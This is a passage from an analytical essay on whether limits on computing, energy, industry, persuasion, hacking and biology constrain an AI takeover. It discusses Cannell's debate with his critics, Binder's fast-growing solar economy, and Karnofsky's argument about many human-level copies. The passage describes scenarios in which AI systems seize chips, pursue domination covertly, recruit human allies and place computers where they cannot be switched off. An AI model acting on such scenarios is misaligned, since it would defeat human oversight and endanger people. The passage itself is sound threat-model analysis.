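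The software estimate is much less certain. Forethought estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 calculations. Before GPT-6 existed, it guessed that training the model would take 10^29, assuming that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would match the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If a calculation in the model is worth as much as one in a brain, the model learns five orders of magnitude less efficiently than a person. Forethought then adds four to ten more, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and because evolution had to build brains out of living cells. The total is nine to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

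The ends of that range differ by a factor of a million. The comparison with people is also doubtful, because a language model is trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so some of its extra training gives it knowledge that no person has. A trillion times as much effective compute may also produce far less than a trillion times as much ability. In weather forecasting, for example, each tenfold gain in accuracy extends the forecast by only a few days.

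Even so, the lowest of these estimates, a 50-fold gain for ordinary chips, is far more than motors or solar panels could offer. The argument from limits applies to computing only if these gains are out of reach in practice, and a sceptic has to show that they are.

### The dispute over brains and cells

In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Jacob Cannell (2023), who has worked on graphics processors and neural networks, argues that brains and living cells are already close to the best that is practical. He is responding to a scenario he attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an AI system about as capable as a person rewrites its own software, becomes orders of magnitude more capable within hours or days, and then invents nanotechnology and kills everyone. This could happen only if designs far better than brains and cells were possible.

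Yudkowsky wrote that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell estimates that the brain's synapses, the connections between neurons, perform 10^14 operations a second on 10 watts, or 10^-13 joules per operation. A millionth of that would be about 0.6 electronvolts, which he considers too little for any conventional computer to work reliably.

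Cannell's reason is thermal noise. If an energy barrier of height E holds a bit in place, the chance that noise flips it is roughly exp(−E/(kB × T)). At room temperature, that is about 2% for a barrier of 0.1 electronvolts and 2 × 10^-17 for a barrier of 1 electronvolt. He therefore allows about 1 electronvolt for a reliable bit, some 50 times Landauer's minimum of 0.018 electronvolts. A synaptic operation involves many bits.

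The blogger DaemonicSigil replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) that a computer needs this energy to hold a bit but could recover most of it when erasing the bit, rather than turning it all into heat. By DaemonicSigil's calculation, the minimum energy needed to multiply two 8-bit numbers is less than 0.32 electronvolts, whereas Cannell had estimated about 6,000 for the equivalent operation in a brain. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

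Cannell answered that conventional chips do turn all of this energy into heat. Recovering it would take reversible computers, which hardly anyone is developing, and optical links are too bulky to replace the short wires on a chip. But his critics were asking about the limits set by physics, and he conceded that exotic computers could eventually be more efficient and that he should have been more careful to write "limits for conventional computation".

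They also disagreed about wires. Cannell modelled a wire as a row of tiny tiles, each of which copies the bit to the next and loses energy, and arrived at a minimum of about 10 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. The researcher Steven Byrnes objected that the voltage along a short wire rises everywhere at almost the same time, so no copying takes place. Another participant tested the bound on a real product, a 100-metre coaxial cable. The most information such a cable can carry is

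C = B × log2(1 + S/N)

bits a second, where B is the bandwidth, S the power of the signal that arrives and N the power of the noise. If 1 watt goes in at 5 gigahertz, 0.094 watts arrive and the cable can carry about 160 billion bits a second. The other 0.906 watts become heat, which comes to about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of Cannell's minimum. The cable is far thicker than a wire on a chip, so the example doesn't show that chip designers could do as well, but it does show that Cannell's minimum isn't a law of physics.

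These arguments come from a contest described in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*. Byrnes, DaemonicSigil and two others each won $150 for original technical arguments. The prizes were not a verdict on who was right. The organiser, a self-described layman who had once given a talk on Cannell's view, became much more sceptical of it and thought the tile model was probably invalid.

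Cannell's numbers may still be roughly right for ordinary chips. He estimates that a brain does the equivalent of about 10^16 ordinary calculations a second. At 10 watts, that is 10^15 per joule, 100 times Forethought's figure for today's chips. The 200-fold improvement still available to CMOS would therefore make chips only about twice as efficient as the brain.

But an AI may not need to be more efficient than a brain to take over. A commenter on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* points out that it would hardly matter if an AI system used 1,000 times as much power as a brain. At Cannell's 10 watts per brain, that is 10 kilowatts, which costs about a dollar an hour at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. Others replied that a superintelligence could run on hardware the size of a factory. A jet may likewise use more calories per mile than a bird, but it flies faster and carries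 passengers. According to one of his critics, Cannell accepted that energy would not tightly constrain early human-level systems.

His case against a sudden takeoff depends on limits to computing power as well as energy. He estimated that training a human-level system takes 10^24 to 10^26 calculations, that each further level of ability takes ten times as many as the last, and that all the world's high-end AI chips together could do about 10^26 a day. If human level takes 10^26, an AI system that had seized all those chips would need ten days to reach the next level. If it takes only 10^24, the system could advance two levels in about a day and a third in another ten days.

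These figures date from 2023, when Cannell thought that renting every flagship AI chip in the world would cost a little over $1 million an hour, or about $9 billion a year. By the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, Anthropic alone was spending on compute at a rate of almost $40 billion a year. A developer could therefore now own as much computing as Cannell expected an AI system would need to steal. He warned that better chips would shift his estimates, but he also expected the rest of civilisation to become harder to overpower as it gained its own AI systems.

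He gives less support for his claim about software. He argues that evolution and human researchers independently arrived at neural networks, so a radically better method probably doesn't exist. He also says that video game programmers soon exhausted what each new generation of hardware could do. One of his critics replied that he at least attempted an impossibility proof for hardware, but has nothing like one for reasoning software. The game programmers were also all human, so they may have reached the same plateau without reaching the hardware's limit.

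Cannell argues that cells already copy DNA and rearrange matter using close to the least possible energy, so no superintelligence could build nanomachines that are much more efficient than cells. Even if he is right, such machines could still be dangerous because of what they make or where they can survive. He accepts that an AI system could kill many people with an engineered virus, but he expects that wiping out humanity this way would be very hard.

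Cannell's conclusion is narrower than the title of his first essay suggests. He calls a takeoff within days possible but unlikely, and he expects AI systems with bad goals to pursue world domination covertly. If AI ends humanity, he thinks it will probably do so by slowly outcompeting people in the economy.

### Growth in quantity

AI systems could also gain power by building more of what people already know how to build. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast the economy could grow if AI and robots did all the work with no new technology. He uses American government tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He finds that physical output could double about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time.

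Such growth is impossible today because nobody can manufacture workers. A country that doubled its machine tools would have no one to run the new ones, so countries consume about four-fifths of their output and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. An automated economy could put nearly all its output into expansion. If a sector takes T years to produce enough to replace itself and all its inputs, it can grow at a rate of at most 1/T per year, so doubling takes at least 0.69 × T years.

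Energy is the slowest sector with present technology. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power* gives T as 1.57 years for an electricity industry built on ordinary solar panels, so the industry can't double in less than 1.1 years. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion*, an earlier Forethought essay, had objected to claims of faster growth on these grounds, since a solar-powered factory can't copy itself until its panels have repaid the energy used to make them.

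Binder proposes a panel designed to last one year instead of 25. It is a plastic film, similar to the sheeting farmers lay over crops, containing two layers of perovskite half a micrometre thick. A square metre weighs about 100 grams and takes 4.1 million joules to make. With average sunlight of 200 watts per square metre, an efficiency of 25% and a fifth of the power lost to dust, heat and other causes, it delivers 40 watts. At that rate, it generates the energy used to make it in 1.2 days. Including cables, batteries for the night and a 1,000-kilometre power line raises the total to 10.4 days.

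The factories take energy to build as well, and in a fast-growing economy they have little time to pay for themselves. Binder includes them with the equation

g × T0 + g² × K = 1

where g is the daily growth rate, T0 is the 10.4 days, and K is 154 days squared, a measure of the energy tied up in the factories. The solution is 0.054, which means doubling every 13 days. Delays in construction and supply lengthen that to 16. Across four versions of the design, the result ranges from nine to 23 days.

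Smelting is as mature as the sceptics suppose, but Binder's design hardly depends on improving it. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the thermodynamic minimum energy, a ratio that has barely changed in decades. Today's silicon panels have an energy payback time of about a year. Binder's design cuts this to 10.4 days, mostly by using less material and accepting a short life. If every material in the system took only its theoretical minimum energy to produce, the payback time would fall by about another factor of three, to 3.4 days.

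The design needs several things that nobody has yet shown to work. A catalyst in its batteries has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, and its perovskite panels would have to survive a year outdoors. Binder used an AI model to work out the lightest factory for each step, and many of the results are leaner than the equipment in comparable industries today. Known reserves of caesium and iodine would run out at around 100 terawatts, a few times the world's present power use, though Binder thinks seawater could supply iodine and designs without caesium should be possible. He also warns that robots and computer chips, which have long supply chains, could limit the economy more than energy does.

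All of these figures are upper bounds, and growth would be slower at first. Binder expects total output to take several years to double initially, because few robots exist to start the process and the machine tools for making more are scarce. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* leaves out robots building robots, because that would matter only once many capable robots were already at work. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, AI systems first direct human workers, then run robot factories, and only later use nanotechnology, by which time the amount of physical labour might double in days or weeks.

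Some doubt that such growth would happen even if it is possible, because people may not want it and governments could forbid it. Binder replies that any country that allowed it would soon be far richer than the others, so at least one would allow it. He also argues that a few jobs that only people can do would not stop it, because workers freed from other jobs could fill them. If people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before workers ran short.

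In a contest, the extra output could matter more than better weapons. With yearly doubling, a two-year head start means four times the production. Under Lanchester's square law, the smaller side would then need weapons 16 times as effective to fight to a draw, which no improvement to a mature technology could provide. But this advantage would go to whoever controls the factories, which could be a government. AI systems would have to take over the factories or persuade their owners to hand over control. And since the build-up takes years and covers large areas of land, rivals would probably notice and have time to respond.

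### Hacking, persuasion and forecasting

Mental skills have no equivalent of Landauer's limit, so claims about headroom have to rest on argument or tests. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outdo trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argued that chance and missing information limit performance at such tasks more than the human brain does.

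The prediction about persuasion now looks doubtful. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money, so the canvassers achieved at most about a third of what is possible at that task. But donating to charity isn't clearly against the donor's interests, so the narrower claim that Narayanan and Kapoor made could still be right. Persuading a stranger to give a few pounds is also much easier than persuading an official to hand over a password, since the official has been warned and can ask a colleague.

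Forecasting accuracy has a limit, but nobody knows where it is. Researchers commonly measure accuracy with the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If an event really has a probability of q, even a perfect forecaster will score q × (1 − q) on average, or 0.16 when q is 80%. How much better than people a superhuman forecaster could be therefore depends on how much of the uncertainty is real chance.

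In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, scored 0.081 on its ForecastBench test and the best AI model scored 0.101, where lower is better. It extrapolated that AI would match superforecasters around November 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted only that AI would not go well beyond trained people, so a tie would be consistent with their prediction, but a continued fall in AI scores after that would count against it.

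Hacking is different because AI systems are improving at it quickly and the room left depends on the defenders. The length of hacking task that models could complete alone had already been doubling within months. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that the newest models were ahead of that trend. Binder notes that the American government briefly put export controls on the AI model Claude Fable 5 because of its hacking ability.

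Even a superhuman hacker could not exploit a program with no flaws, but defenders have to be very thorough to benefit from this. Suppose a system has 100 serious flaws and an attacker has an independent 5% chance of finding each one. The probability that the attacker finds at least one is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. If the defenders have already repaired 90, the probability is still 40%, and it falls to 5% only when they have repaired 99. Defenders can also use AI to search for flaws, and they can see the whole system, so better AI might eventually help them more than attackers. Until they finish the repairs, an attacker with a short lead could do a great deal of damage.

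### Biology

Physics gives no useful limit on how dangerous an engineered disease could be. Tests of AI in biology don't help much in finding one, because they have mostly measured whether AI helps beginners. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks related to work with viruses. About half could use AI models, and the rest had only the internet. The core tasks were completed by 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

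So few people finished that the trial could have detected only a very large effect. These percentages represent four people in one group and five in the other, and even ten finishers in the AI group would not have been a statistically significant improvement. The AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks. The models dated from mid-2025, so the result may not hold for later ones.

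The trial is good evidence that a lack of hands-on skill still limited beginners at that time. It is weak evidence about takeover, because an AI system attempting takeover would look for trained helpers or automated laboratories rather than beginners.

### Many systems at the human level

Holden Karnofsky, who started the project that led to Binder's work on industry, argues that AI systems could take over without superhuman ability. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), he points out that training an AI system takes far more computing than running it. He concludes that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year. If that many systems, each as capable as a person, tried to take over, he thinks they could succeed by ordinary means, such as earning money, recruiting human allies, and setting up computers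 where nobody could switch them off.

The number of copies a developer could run depends heavily on the ratio of the computing needed for training to the computing needed to run each copy. If training takes 10^30 calculations and a copy needs 10^14 a second, or 3.2 × 10^21 a year, the computing used for training could run about 300 million copies for a year. With figures from the middle of Cannell's range, 10^25 calculations for training and 10^16 a second for each copy, it could run only about 30. The developer of a system that learned as efficiently as a person could therefore run few copies, unless it had far more computing than it had used for training. With all the chips that Cannell counted in 2023, the developer could have run about 100,000.

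Copies may also achieve less than the same number of people. If one copy misjudges a plan, the others are likely to make the same mistake, whereas some of a hundred million different people would notice it. But copies share all their skills, need no training and may find it easier to agree on a goal. Nobody knows which effect is larger with a hundred million copies.

It is also unclear how close today's systems are to the human level that the argument assumes. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six AI models, including the two at the top of its capabilities index, on real tasks from its own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee. One organisation's tasks are a narrow test, and models have been improving quickly, so this result suggests only that the argument doesn't apply yet.

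Grace's point about trust and resources is a more lasting objection, because it applies to hundreds of millions of systems as much as to one. The owners of the computers could also limit what the copies say to one another, or use some of them to monitor the rest. Karnofsky's argument holds only if these precautions fail, or if people hand over money, factories and weapons before they know the systems' goals. Companies already have a commercial reason to give AI systems more access and less supervision, and no limit on technology prevents this.
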